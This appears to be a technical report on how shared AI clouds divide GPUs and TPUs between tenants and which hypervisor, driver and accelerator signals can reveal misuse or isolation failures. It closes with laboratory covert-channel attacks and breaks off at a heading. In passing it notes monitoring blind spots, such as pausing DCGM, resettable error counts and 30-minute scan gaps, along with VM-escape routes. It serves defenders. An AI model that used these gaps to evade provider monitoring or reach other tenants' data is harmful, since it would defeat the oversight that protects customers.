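# Detecting misuse and tenant isolation failures in shared AI clouds from hypervisor, GPU and TPU signals

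## How accelerators are shared and where the boundaries lie

An AI cloud rents out computers for training and running AI models. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs that clouds rent out. Google makes its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). An accelerator that serves one customer often sits idle for part of the day, so providers put several customers, called tenants, on the same equipment. Tenants have no particular reason to trust one another.

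A provider in this position worries about misuse and boundary violations. Misuse is when a tenant runs something the provider forbids, such as cryptocurrency mining on a stolen account. A boundary violation is when a tenant reads, alters or controls something that belongs to another tenant or the provider and that the design should have kept out of reach. To catch either, providers collect security signals, which are recorded events or measurements that change the probability that misuse or a violation is under way. A refused memory access could be a signal, and so could an odd pattern of power draw. But the same event can be routine under one kind of rental and alarming under another, so a provider has to know how the machine is divided before it can interpret a signal.

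### One job, from the container to the network

Suppose a customer rents a virtual machine (VM) with one GPU and starts a training run. A VM behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, though several may run on one physical server. The hypervisor is the software layer that runs the VMs and keeps them apart.

The training program usually runs in a container, which bundles it with its libraries and gives it a private view of files and processes. All containers on an operating system share its kernel, the core of the system, which has full control of the machine. Here that kernel belongs to the guest operating system inside the VM, so a program that broke out of its container would still be inside a VM that the program's owner already controls.

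To use the GPU, the program calls the GPU driver, privileged software that runs in the guest's kernel. The driver writes commands to the GPU's registers and gives the GPU the training data's location in the server's memory. The GPU then fetches the data by direct memory access (DMA), without the main processor copying each byte.

DMA is the dangerous step because the tenant controls the driver that directs the device, and a device that could read and write any address on the server could read every other VM's memory. Linux gives virtual machines access to devices through a framework called VFIO, and the kernel documentation's *VFIO* page describes DMA as "by far the most critical aspect for maintaining a secure environment". The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device may read or write. It translates each address the device requests into a physical one, using a table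 in which the hypervisor maps only one VM's memory. A request for any address outside that table fails.

After this set-up, the guest's driver and the GPU exchange commands and data directly, with little involvement from the hypervisor. This is fast, but it also means that the hypervisor does not inspect the work.

The IOMMU can only stop traffic that reaches it. GPUs, network cards and drives share PCI Express (PCIe) connections, and some PCIe bridges can pass a request straight from one device to another, bypassing the IOMMU. Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups, each of which the hardware can isolate from all other devices. Linux assigns each whole group to one owner because isolation between devices within a group is not guaranteed. An administrator can switch VFIO into a mode with no IOMMU protection, which the Linux kernel documentation labels unsafe.

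A job that needs several GPUs also sends data between them by other routes. Inside a server, NVIDIA's NVLink connects the GPUs, often through switch chips called NVSwitches. Between servers, the data travel over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a faster network common in supercomputers. Even a correct IOMMU table does not control which GPUs can exchange data over NVLink. Red Hat, which sells software for running shared GPU platforms, makes this point about what it calls the fabric. It says a provider has to enforce isolation at four layers: the hardware, the fabric, the virtualization software and the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. It attributes most production failures to mismatches between these layers rather than to hardware limits. It gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible because separate programs configure each layer.

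### Six ways to divide the hardware

The job above had a whole GPU and a VM around it. Providers also sell smaller and larger shares.

| Way of sharing | What a tenant has to itself | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on one host, one GPU each | A GPU, and a private view of files and processes | Host kernel, GPU driver, GPU interconnect, server firmware |
| Time-slicing between containers | Turns on a GPU | All of the above, plus the GPU's memory, caches and compute units |
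| MIG | A fixed part of one GPU's compute units, cache and memory | GPU firmware, power supply and PCIe link; also the driver and kernel if the tenants run in containers |
| vGPU | A VM with its own driver and a fixed amount of GPU memory | NVIDIA's manager software on the hypervisor, GPU firmware; in time-sliced modes, compute units and their scheduler |
| Passthrough | A VM and one or more whole GPUs | Hypervisor, server firmware, PCIe switches, often the NVSwitches |
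| Bare metal | A whole server | The networks between servers; firmware, drives and memory with earlier and later tenants |

Under all six the tenants also depend on one cluster scheduler and on one management network, over which the provider controls its machines.

Containers on a common host are the cheapest arrangement, and their isolation depends the most on software. Two tenants may each have their own GPU and still send every request to the same kernel and driver. Red Hat gives the example of a driver upgrade where one tenant needs version 560 and another needs version 550. The host has only one driver, so one tenant cannot get the version it needs. More seriously, a flaw in the kernel or driver that any container can trigger puts the whole host at risk. An attack that uses such a flaw to gain control of the host is a container escape.

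Time-slicing lets several containers take turns on one GPU. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* warns that it provides no memory or compute isolation, and NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says it provides no memory or fault isolation. (Kubernetes is the most widely used program for placing containers on servers.) A tenant still cannot simply read its neighbour's data, because each program on a GPU has a separate address space, as on an ordinary processor (NVIDIA, 2024). But time-slicing does not divide the memory itself, so one program can use it all up, and a fault in one program can bring down the others. Teams inside one company may accept these risks, but time-slicing is poorly suited to tenants who have no reason to trust each other.

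Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip physically. NVIDIA introduced it with the A100 generation and has since extended it to the B200 and other Blackwell chips. The 40 GB A100 has eight 5 GB memory slices and seven compute slices, which an administrator can combine into at most seven GPU instances. The smallest instance has one slice of each. Each instance also has its own crossbar ports, second-level cache banks and memory controllers, so a tenant that floods its own cache should not slow down its neighbour. NVIDIA also disables direct GPU-to-GPU transfers in MIG mode.

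According to the guide, an administrator can split a GPU instance further into compute instances, which share its memory and engines. Programs in two of these compute instances can exchange data through NVIDIA's inter-process communication, which programs in two GPU instances cannot do. A provider that put two tenants in separate compute instances of the same GPU instance would therefore lose most of MIG's protection despite using it. The separation between full GPU instances also covers only the listed parts of the chip, and laboratory attacks have found gaps in it.

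vGPU is NVIDIA's software for presenting a share of a physical GPU to a VM as if it were a device of its own. NVIDIA describes two pieces: a manager that runs on the hypervisor, and a driver that runs in each guest. The manager sets aside a fixed amount of GPU memory when it creates a vGPU, and that vGPU keeps exclusive use of the memory until the manager destroys it. The compute units are another matter. In the plain time-sliced mode every VM uses all of them in turn. A MIG-backed vGPU has the compute units of its own MIG instance. A third mode, which arrived with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card, puts several VMs on one MIG instance and has them take turns within it.

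"Time-slicing" can mean sharing a GPU between containers with no division of memory, or between vGPUs with separate VMs, separate drivers and fixed memory. NVIDIA says all three vGPU modes provide strong memory and fault isolation, yet it recommends the plain time-sliced mode for "non-strict isolation requirements". That caution seems right, because tenants who take turns on the same compute units can at least notice the effects of each other's load. The vGPU manager is a further concern in every mode, because a flaw in this privileged software, which serves all the guests on a card, could expose all of them.

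Passthrough does not use the manager; the hypervisor gives one VM direct and exclusive use of a physical GPU. According to NVIDIA's vGPU manual, only the driver in that VM operates the card. *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025) describes how the cloud company Fly.io chose passthrough over both MIG and vGPU. The company still had to study other problems, including device-to-device requests over PCIe, NVLink connections between GPUs, and altered GPU firmware that could remain after the tenant who altered it had left.

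With NVLink, much of the boundary between tenants can lie outside the GPU. NVIDIA (2019), in a guide to its Fabric Manager software that it has updated for later servers, describes two ways to combine passthrough with NVSwitches. One is to give each VM its own switches. This keeps the tenants physically separate but wastes capacity. On an A100 server, a two-GPU VM gets one switch and can use only 2 of the 12 NVLinks on each GPU. The hypervisor must also disable the links that lead elsewhere, filter the guest's writes to the switch registers, and ensure that no other device under the guest's control can access the switches.

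The alternative, which NVIDIA recommends, gives one trusted service VM control of all the switches. Tenants get full bandwidth and cannot see the switches. But they share them, so their isolation depends on the service VM configuring the partitions correctly rather than on a physical division.

### Bare metal

A bare-metal tenant rents the entire server and chooses its operating system, with no hypervisor or other tenants on the machine. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* guidance calls running different tenants' VMs on one server "inherently less secure" than limiting the server to a single tenant, and advises providers to use single-tenant servers where they can.

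This moves the boundary out to the edge of the machine. NVIDIA publishes software for running such fleets and lists among its operating principles the assumption that the machine is untrustworthy. The provider keeps control through two small computers attached to the server. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets an operator restart the server, read its sensors and update its firmware even when the main operating system is down. According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, the provider manages the DPU independently of the host, so a tenant with full control of the server should still be unable to rewrite the network rules.

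The Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink networks need separate isolation rules, which NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* page describes. The DPU gives each tenant's private Ethernet network its own routing table. The InfiniBand manager issues partition keys and lets only servers with the same key communicate. The NVLink manager assigns links to one tenant at a time. Tenants have no access to the BMC, the start-up firmware or the management network. A mistake in any one of these settings could connect two tenants whose servers are otherwise separate.

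Bare-metal tenants also share a server over time, since each new customer gets the drives, memory and firmware that the last one used. Under NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* requirements, cloud partners must cryptographically erase the drives between tenants, wipe GPU memory, and reset both the start-up firmware settings and the TPM, a chip that stores keys and records of how the machine started. If a provider skips a step, one tenant's data or tampering can carry over to the next.

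### How Google attaches and divides TPUs

Google rents TPUs in whole chips. The smallest unit listed in Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* is a VM with one chip, and the document lists nothing like MIG. Two tenants therefore do not seem to share a chip on current models.

A TPU, like a GPU, depends on a host computer, which sends it data and collects the results. On the v6e generation, the host and chip are connected over PCIe, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* page. The customer works in a TPU VM, a Linux virtual machine on a computer wired to the chips. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* page states that the customer has root access to the VM and can run arbitrary code, so older accounts of TPUs as a sealed service that accepts only model code are outdated.

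The newest generation, TPU7x, comes only in VMs that occupy a full four-chip host. The v6e's larger slices use half-host VMs of four chips each, and its one-chip VM has a quarter of a network card. Google Cloud's description of these VMs does not specify whether the other half of a host can go to another customer. If it can, two TPU tenants share a hypervisor, a network card and server firmware, much as two passthrough tenants do on a GPU server.

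Jobs that need more chips run on a slice, which is a set of chips in the same pod that communicate over Google's own inter-chip interconnect. A pod is one large installation, with 256 chips in the v6e generation and 9,216 in TPU7x. If a job needs several slices, the traffic between them goes over the ordinary data-center network.

In some TPU generations, the separation between slices is partly physical. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, describe racks of 64 chips and 16 hosts, with fixed electrical cables inside each rack. Optical switches connect up to 64 racks by turning tiny mirrors that steer light from one fibre to another. If the mirrors set up no path between two slices, no signal can pass, which Jouppi and colleagues call air-gapped isolation between customers. This is a stronger barrier than a routing rule, but it does not separate slices within a rack. On one day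 in November 2022, 29% of the slices in use on TPU v4 were smaller than a rack. Two such slices in the same rack share its fixed cabling, so something other than the mirrors has to keep them apart. The air gap also does not cover the data-center network that connects the hosts.

Google's public pages describe how the layers beneath a tenant work in much less detail than NVIDIA's do. Google Cloud's architecture page covers slices and topologies at length but omits the IOMMU and the firmware. An outsider can therefore map a shared NVIDIA server fairly completely but a TPU host only partially.

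### Three events a monitor might look for

The most serious event is a tenant reaching the host, either by escaping a container or VM and taking control of the software beneath it, or by taking over the BMC or the firmware. Whoever controls the host can often alter the logs that would have revealed the intrusion, and can usually read the data of every tenant on it, unless hardware encryption shuts the host out too (confidential computing). The evidence of an intrusion depends on the kind of rental. Loading a new kernel module is routine on a bare-metal server or inside a VM, where the tenant owns the kernel, but suggests an escape when a tenant's program does it on a host that several tenants' containers share.

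A tenant can also reach a neighbour without breaking into the host. It might read data the neighbour left in memory that nobody wiped, or connect to the neighbour's server through a misconfigured network. It might also use a side channel, timing its own work on a shared cache and inferring from the delays what the neighbour is doing. A side-channel attack of this kind uses only operations that the hardware permits, so no component refuses them or records a refusal.

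A tenant's allocation can be misused without breaking any technical boundary. For example, someone might steal a customer's password, rent eight GPUs on the account and mine cryptocurrency. The login succeeds, the hypervisor starts the VM the account requests, every DMA request falls inside that VM's memory, and the network carries ordinary traffic to the internet. The isolation mechanisms are working correctly, because they check whether each requested resource belongs to the tenant, and these resources do. There is even less sign of misuse when a tenant trains a model that the provider's terms prohibit, since the account is genuine and the model uses the same matrix multiplications as a permitted one.

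Detecting isolation failures and detecting misuse are therefore different tasks. Reading another tenant's memory is wrong whatever the purpose, and in principle a single record can prove that it happened. Misuse depends on the tenant's purpose, which no register or address table contains. The provider has to infer that purpose from how the tenant uses hardware it is entitled to use, and some honest customers will use theirs in much the same way.

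## What system documentation says each layer can record

Manuals from chip makers and cloud companies describe most of the records that a provider could search for misuse or a boundary violation. They are good evidence of what each layer can log and how often, but they do not establish that these logs have ever caught anyone. The companies designed most of the accelerator records for other purposes. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a reason for each item collected by the agent behind Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service. It lists security among the reasons for recording a machine's software versions, firmware and network addresses, but the reasons it gives for the recurring GPU measurements are hardware health, capacity, cost and performance.

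### Utilization and activity readings

The simplest source is NVML, NVIDIA's management library, which reports readings for a whole device, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use. The nvidia-smi command prints these readings and, in its repeating mode, updates them every five seconds by default.

Utilization is easy to misread as a measure of how much of the GPU is in use. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one program was executing on the GPU. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. A program that kept a single compute unit busy throughout the period would therefore produce a reading of 100%, even if a hundred other units were idle. Cryptocurrency mining and language model training can produce the same reading.

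The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), NVIDIA's monitoring software for large installations, adds more specific readings from hardware counters. NVIDIA's *Profiling* guide describes one reading for the fraction of time that the compute units had work assigned to them, including work that was only waiting for memory. It describes others for the fraction of cycles in which the chip used its tensor cores (circuits for matrix multiplication), its ordinary arithmetic units or its memory. These readings help a little in detecting misuse. Training a neural network usually keeps the tensor cores busy, so a customer who claims to train models but never uses the tensor cores would be worth investigating. But many legitimate scientific simulations don't use tensor cores either.

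DCGM takes one reading a second by default and at most ten. Each reading is an average over the interval, so it doesn't show how activity varied within that interval. A tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the compute units ran at full load for the whole interval, or that all of them did for a fifth of it. A gigabyte sent over NVLink in one burst gives the same one-second reading as a gigabyte sent steadily over the second. If two tenants signalled to each other by switching their load on and off a thousand times a second, the average would hardly change. NVIDIA says these readings cannot identify which GPU program or instruction produced a value.

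DCGM's readings also have gaps. The hardware can read only certain counters together, so DCGM alternates between counters that can't be read together, and a monitor that polls too often gets zeros. Developer tools that need the same counters also conflict with DCGM, so NVIDIA recommends pausing it while such a tool runs. The pause applies to every GPU that the monitoring process covers, and the readings are blank until someone resumes collection. An intruder with administrator rights could also pause DCGM, and the pause would look like routine debugging.

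On a GPU split with MIG, DCGM can report each instance separately as well as the whole chip. In NVIDIA's example, two instances together hold 84 of the 98 compute units available in MIG mode. Each runs at 98.6%, and the whole GPU shows about 84.5%. If each instance has a different tenant, the separate figures are more useful to the provider because the combined figure would not show whose load had changed.

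### Memory errors and link errors

GPU memory in data centers usually includes error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the chip repair one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA's tools keep recent and lifetime counts of each kind of error. When part of the memory fails, older GPUs stop using the whole page that contains it, while GPUs from the A100 generation onward replace the faulty row with a spare.

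NVIDIA's *Health Monitoring* guide lists the conditions that DCGM treats as failures, including 63 retired pages on one GPU, or more than 15 pages retired because of double-bit errors with at least one in the past week. These thresholds suit someone deciding when to replace a card. A security team would instead look for a sudden rise in errors under one tenant's job, which could come from an attacker deliberately flipping bits by repeatedly accessing the same rows of memory to disturb the rows beside them. Heat or an ageing chip could also cause such a rise, and the error count alone is not enough to identify the cause.

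A user with root privileges can reset the recent counts to zero with NVIDIA's command-line tool. A passthrough tenant has root privileges inside its own VM, so the recent counts are weak evidence about that tenant. The lifetime counts are better evidence because the tool cannot clear them on A100-generation and later chips.

The connections between devices have their own counters. When a PCIe transfer fails, the hardware sends the data again, and the GPU counts a replay. DCGM warns when there are more than eight replays in a minute. On NVLink, it counts failed checksums and link recoveries, and it treats more than 100 checksum errors a second on a link as a failure. Tampering with a card or its connections might produce such errors, but bad cabling is a much more common cause. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* instructions for several link errors start with checking the mechanical connections.

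The traffic counters are more relevant to theft. A tenant copying a stolen model off a GPU has to move many gigabytes over some link, and DCGM would record the bytes. It would also record the traffic when an honest customer saves a checkpoint, a copy of a partly trained model. NVIDIA cautions that a "Healthy" result from DCGM means only that none of the enabled rules found an incident in the data kept. If an operator has enabled rules for memory but none for NVLink, the result doesn't cover NVLink.

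### Xid codes

When something goes wrong on an NVIDIA GPU, the driver writes a numbered error report, called an Xid, to the operating system's log. Several Xids record a refused memory access, which makes them look at first like the best security signals a GPU offers.

The driver logs Xid 31, for example, when the GPU's memory-management unit, which translates and checks addresses, reports a fault such as an attempt to use an illegal address. A tenant probing for a neighbour's data would trigger this code, but so would a program that miscounts the length of an array. In its *Xid Errors* guide, NVIDIA attributes the code mostly to application bugs, with driver and hardware bugs as alternatives. Xid 13 is a more general fault, and NVIDIA's chart marks all seven possible causes for it, from a mistake in the user's program to overheating. NVIDIA adds that corrupted memory could in theory cause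 almost any error, so a code is only a starting point for an operator's investigation.

The names of NVIDIA's Xid error codes can mislead. Xid 110 is a "security fault error", but NVIDIA expects it to be rare unless hardware has failed, and recommends undoing recent hardware changes and cold-booting the machine. Xid 137 is closer to a real boundary violation. It indicates an illegal access to another GPU's memory over NVLink, which a provider would expect to see if a tenant tried to reach GPUs outside its partition and the hardware blocked it, but NVIDIA says the typical cause is an application bug.

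Xid 94 marks an error that the GPU confined to one application, and Xid 95 marks one that affected several and requires a reset. If tenants take turns on one GPU, an Xid 95 can mean that one tenant's work failed because of an error that surfaced during another's, which is an isolation failure even if nobody intended it.

For chips from the A100 generation onward, NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* sets out a longer procedure. The operator keeps the whole message with its timestamps, looks for other Xids around it, and checks them against a list of rules for combinations of codes, because a single code may not satisfy a rule. The procedure ends in an action such as restarting the application, resetting the GPU or contacting support. A security team would have to add its own rules, for instance to flag a tenant whose jobs keep causing illegal-address faults on one GPU after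 another.

Using Xids also requires access to the log, which depends on the kind of rental. If tenants run in containers on a common host, the driver belongs to the host and the provider can read every tenant's Xids. In a VM with passthrough, the customer controls the driver. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* tells customers to install it themselves, and the Xid messages then go to the log of the customer's operating system. The provider would need the customer to forward that log, which someone mining on a stolen account has no reason to do.

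### When the readings stop

Missing data often has an ordinary explanation, even though a tenant can silence records inside its own VM. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines GPUs at a computing center in Göttingen that had "fallen off the bus", meaning that the driver could no longer reach them over PCIe. The center's staff had listed seven such incidents, five of which had complete enough records to analyse. Temperature, power and utilization often looked normal right up to the failure. Then some or all of the GPU's readings disappeared.

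Five incidents on two servers show that a broken GPU can look much like one whose monitoring somebody has switched off, but they are too few to say how common this is. A provider can tell the two apart more easily with a source outside the tenant's control, such as the server's management controller, which can report whether the GPU still responds.

### The host's view of a GPU job

Where the provider runs the host's kernel, it can watch the programs that use the GPU. The usual tool is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small, checked programs into the Linux kernel to record events such as file accesses, network connections and system calls (requests from a program to the kernel).

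The host kernel can record little of what happens on the GPU itself. Edera's *GPU Runtime Security* explains that launching work on a GPU appears to the kernel as a single opaque call to the driver. The instructions that follow run on the GPU and make no system calls. Transfers between GPUs over NVLink also bypass the host kernel. Edera sells isolation software, so it has an interest in making this point. Its description of the hardware seems right, but it goes too far in treating NVIDIA's kernel driver as a closed box, since NVIDIA now publishes source code for a version of it.

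Host records are more useful for detecting interference between tenants. Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure*, combined eBPF records taken 100 times a second with NVML readings taken 10 times a second. They ran a communication benchmark on a server with four A100 GPUs and disturbed it in four ways: with heavy disk traffic, a competing processor load, bursts of network traffic and a lowered power limit. Their system identified the right cause in 81% to 88% of cases, taking six to eight seconds. A neighbouring tenant could cause these kinds of disturbance by accident or on purpose, and the system cannot tell which. Darzi and colleagues also note that they could not observe the GPU's internal scheduler, so the system could miss problems that begin inside the GPU.

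### Counters for a single GPU program

CUPTI, the profiling interface for NVIDIA's GPU programming system CUDA, provides much finer records. Developers use tools built on it to find out why their code is slow. DCGM gives one average for everything that ran in a second, but CUPTI can measure how many instructions of each type a single GPU program executed, how often it found its data in the cache, and how long its threads waited. It can also record when each program started and finished.

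Profiler data is more useful for recognising what a tenant is doing, but it is harder for a provider to get. The profiler normally runs inside the tenant's own process, which the provider cannot access under passthrough. A chip can also read only so many counters at once, so a profiler collecting a full set may have to run the same GPU program several times. Developers will accept that in a few minutes of testing, but a paying customer would not during a month of training.

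The counters are also a risk, because a tenant who can read them on a shared GPU may learn something about another tenant's work. NVIDIA has required administrator privileges to read them since version 418.43 of its Linux driver. A provider that opened access to them to improve its monitoring would have to keep tenants from reading them.

### What a TPU reports

Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* gives a shorter list of measurements for TPUs, including TensorCore utilization, duty cycle, memory in use and memory bandwidth. A TensorCore is a main computing core of a TPU and is unrelated to NVIDIA's tensor cores. Duty cycle is the percentage of time during which the chip was processing anything, much like NVML's utilization. TensorCore utilization compares the operations the core performed with the number it could have performed, so it distinguishes a chip running near its capacity from one that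 is active but doing little computation.

According to Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* guide, the library measures TensorCore utilization for 10 microseconds in every second, and customers cannot change this. Such samples may fairly represent a training run that repeats the same steps for days, but they would most likely miss a short burst of unusual activity. The library updates duty cycle and memory use every five seconds by default.

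Two other Google tools give more detail. TPU-Z, part of the same library, takes a snapshot of every core attached to a host, recording the position the core has reached in its program, the programs waiting in its queue, and a fingerprint of the running program. Google offers TPU-Z for finding out why a large job has frozen. In principle, a provider could compare the fingerprints with those of known forbidden programs, roughly as antivirus software does with files, though a changed model would presumably have a new fingerprint. The other tool is the XProf profiler. Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026) describes its always-on buffer, which holds the last 90 seconds of trace data so that a user who notices a problem can save what led up to it.

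All of these metrics are meant for the customer and appear in Google's Cloud Monitoring service under the customer's project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources. The program that collects them runs inside the customer's VM. It comes installed on Google's TPU system images, but a customer who builds a different image has to add it. Chatterjee and Nasiri's *Stop Training Blind* gives the single command that stops the program. It also explains that the measurements go to Monarch, Google's global monitoring database, so Google holds a copy while the program runs. Neither guide covers whether Google's security staff search that copy.

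Google Cloud's list includes one metric from outside the VM, a count of attempts to exceed the project's TPU quota. It might be the most useful item on the list for catching a hijacked account. A thief who wants as many chips as possible will probably hit the limit soon, but so will a legitimate team that has just scaled up. The published TPU metrics include no ECC counts and no catalogue of error codes like NVIDIA's.

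### Events the hypervisor can log

Under passthrough, the tenant controls many of the accelerator's records. The hypervisor's records are safer because a tenant has to break out of its VM before it can alter them.

A VM's code runs directly on the server's processor most of the time. When it does something the hypervisor has to handle, the processor suspends the guest, records the reason and switches to the hypervisor, which is called a VM exit. Timer interrupts cause exits, as does the instruction for checking which features the processor has. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, counts exits and can trace each one with its reason. An attacker who tried many obscure privileged instructions in search of a flaw would produce an unusual mix of exit reasons, but so might an operating system detecting its hardware at startup. A busy VM can exit thousands of times a second, so a provider would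 need to know what is normal for that kind of guest to interpret the mix. Commands to a passthrough GPU normally cause no exits, so a VM that has used its GPU heavily for a week may look nearly idle in these records.

A hypercall is an exit that the guest triggers deliberately. The guest's kernel calls the hypervisor as an ordinary program calls a kernel, for example to wake one of its other virtual processors. The code that handles hypercalls is privileged and reads values that the tenant chose, so it is a natural target for a VM escape. An attacker testing it might send invalid values or undefined hypercall numbers. KVM returns an error for an unknown hypercall, but a newer guest kernel gets the same error when it checks for a feature that an older hypervisor lacks. Repeated failures are a better clue than a single one, because a kernel has little reason to repeat the check once it has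 received the error.

Some memory accesses also make the processor exit to the hypervisor. The guest's kernel keeps a page table that translates each program's addresses into what the guest takes to be physical memory. The processor then translates those addresses again, using a second table that the hypervisor controls and the guest cannot change. If the second table has no entry for an address, or forbids that kind of access, the processor reports a second-level page-table violation and exits. Code that tried to overwrite a page the hypervisor had marked read-only would trigger one. But hypervisors cause most violations themselves. They often leave memory out of the table until the guest first uses it, and when they move a running VM to another server, they write-protect its memory to find out which pages are still changing. A raw count of violations is therefore nearly worthless. An analyst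 needs to know the address and whether the hypervisor had a reason to expect the access.

Most VMs also have emulated devices, such as a disk controller or network card that exists only as software on the host. The guest's driver writes to the device's registers, and the emulator interprets what it wrote. A mistake in the emulator can let a guest corrupt the emulator's memory and take it over. The VENOM flaw, disclosed in 2015, was in code that emulated a floppy-disk controller. An attack of this kind may produce invalid register values, oversized requests or a crash of the emulator, but buggy drivers produce them too. QEMU, the emulator that usually accompanies KVM, can log such guest errors, but an operator has to turn the logging on.

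IOMMU faults are the records most directly relevant to accelerators. When the IOMMU blocks a memory request, it records the device, the address, and whether the request was a read or a write. The host gets this record even if the tenant controls the driver. If a passthrough tenant tried to use its GPU to access another VM's memory, the provider could use the record to look up who was renting that GPU at the time. Similar faults also occur without misuse. A driver may release a buffer while the device is still writing to it, or a device may continue old work after a reset. An address just beyond a recently released buffer suggests a bug, while a sweep across large ranges of memory would be hard to explain innocently.

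The IOMMU log records only refused requests. If an administrator has mapped too much memory by mistake, the IOMMU allows hostile requests to that memory and logs nothing. It also logs nothing when a request passes directly from one PCIe device to another without reaching the IOMMU. More generally, the hypervisor's logs are better at showing failed attacks than successful ones. After a VM escape, the attacker's code runs as part of the host, where it no longer causes guest exits or hypercalls.

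### Reading a guest's memory from outside

Besides waiting for events, the hypervisor can usually read the guest's memory directly, a technique called virtual machine introspection. But it reads only bytes, so to find the list of running programs it has to work out which operating system the guest uses and where that system keeps the list.

Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* describes a service Google sells that reads a running VM's memory from the hypervisor without pausing the VM. The service needs no software inside the VM, so an intruder there cannot simply switch it off. To find cryptocurrency miners, it examines application names, each process's CPU use, CPU performance counters, information about the machine code that has run, and hashes of memory pages. A hash is a short value computed from a block of data, and it changes if the data change. The service compares these hashes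 with those of known mining programs. It also searches memory for patterns typical of mining, such as constants used in the calculation. This search should be better at catching a slightly modified miner, because a small change alters the hash but may leave the constants unchanged.

The service also looks for rootkits, which are programs that hide inside a kernel. It compares the kernel's code and read-only data with the hashes expected for that version, and checks that the routines that handle interrupts and system calls are in their proper places. It also looks for processes that are scheduled to run but missing from the kernel's list of processes, which is a sign that something is hiding them. To find ordinary malware, it makes a temporary copy of the VM's disk and scans the files at least once a day.

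Google Cloud scans a VM's memory immediately after creating the VM and then every 30 minutes. The scans could miss a miner that starts just after one scan and stops before the next, although mining for 20 minutes at a time would earn the thief less. Google's listed inputs for mining detection include CPU measurements but no GPU measurements. A program that mines on a GPU still needs a controlling program in ordinary memory, and the service may detect that program.

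The service cannot scan VMs on Arm processors or Confidential VMs, whose memory is encrypted so that the hypervisor cannot read it. The Arm gap matters for AI because NVIDIA pairs some of its largest GPUs with its own Arm processor, Grace. On Windows, the service has limited coverage of miners and does not look for rootkits. It does not scan disks that customers encrypt with keys they supply or manage. Introspection also requires a hypervisor, so it cannot monitor bare-metal tenants.

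A hash match is stronger evidence of misuse than anything in the GPU's counters because it identifies particular software. But hash matching only identifies software that somebody has already catalogued, so it will miss a prohibited AI model that a tenant has just written.

### The signals compared

The sampling rates below are the documented defaults where the companies give them. "Each event" means the layer can record every occurrence if the operator has turned on logging.

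| Signal | Source | Possible attack | Harmless cause | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High utilization | NVML | Mining on a stolen account | Ordinary training | Averages over 1/6 to 1 second |
| Unusual mix of compute, tensor and memory activity | DCGM | Mining or another forbidden workload | Simulation, rendering, inefficient code | Once a second; at most 10 times |
| Instruction and cache counts | CUPTI | A forbidden program with a recognisable profile | A permitted program with similar arithmetic | Each GPU program, while a profiler runs |
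| Illegal-address faults (Xid 13, 31) | GPU driver's log | Probing for other tenants' data | Programming error | Each event |
| Illegal NVLink access (Xid 137) | GPU driver's log | Reaching for GPUs outside the tenant's partition | Programming error | Each event |
| Rise in ECC errors | NVML, DCGM | Deliberate bit flips | Heat, ageing memory | Running count, read at each poll |
| PCIe replays, NVLink errors | DCGM | Tampering with a card or connection | Loose or damaged cabling | Running count, read at each poll |
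| Heavy PCIe or NVLink traffic | DCGM | Copying out a stolen model | Saving a checkpoint, multi-GPU training | Once a second; at most 10 times |
| GPU readings disappear | Monitoring system | Tenant disabled the collector | GPU fell off the bus, collector crashed | Depends on the polling interval |
| TensorCore utilization | TPU monitoring library, Cloud Monitoring | Unauthorised training | Authorised training | 10 microseconds in each second |
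| TPU duty cycle, memory use | TPU monitoring library, Cloud Monitoring | Use of a stolen account | A customer's new job | Every 5 seconds |
| Attempts to exceed TPU quota | Cloud Monitoring | Thief renting as many chips as possible | Growing team, faulty script | Visible within 150 seconds |
| Odd mix of VM exits | Hypervisor | Search for a flaw in the hypervisor | Operating system starting up | Each event |
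| Failed hypercalls | Hypervisor | Attempted VM escape | Guest kernel newer than the hypervisor | Each event |
| Second-level page-table violations | Hypervisor | Writing to protected memory | First use of memory, moving a VM | Each event |
| Emulated-device errors | Device emulator | Attempted VM escape | Buggy driver | Each event |
| IOMMU faults | Host kernel's log | Aiming a GPU at another tenant's memory | Driver released a buffer too early | Each event, though the kernel may limit repeats |
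| Match with known mining code | Introspection | Mining on a stolen account | Mining the customer intended | At creation, then every 30 minutes |
| Altered kernel code | Introspection | Rootkit | Unusual or customised kernel | At creation, then every 30 minutes |

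## Laboratory attacks across the boundary between tenants

Manuals describe how the boundary between tenants is meant to work. Security researchers test whether it works that way by attacking it on hardware they own or rent, usually acting as both attacker and victim. A successful attack is strong evidence that a particular chip leaks or breaks in a particular way, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone attacks paying customers this way.

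Many of these experiments start with a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs use a side channel to pass data across a boundary. One program runs on the victim's side, perhaps hidden in a tampered software library. It can read a secret but has no permitted way to send it out, so it signals to a second program in the attacker's rental. Researchers like covert channels because sending known bits and counting the errors measures how much a boundary leaks under good conditions.

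### Page counters on the GH200

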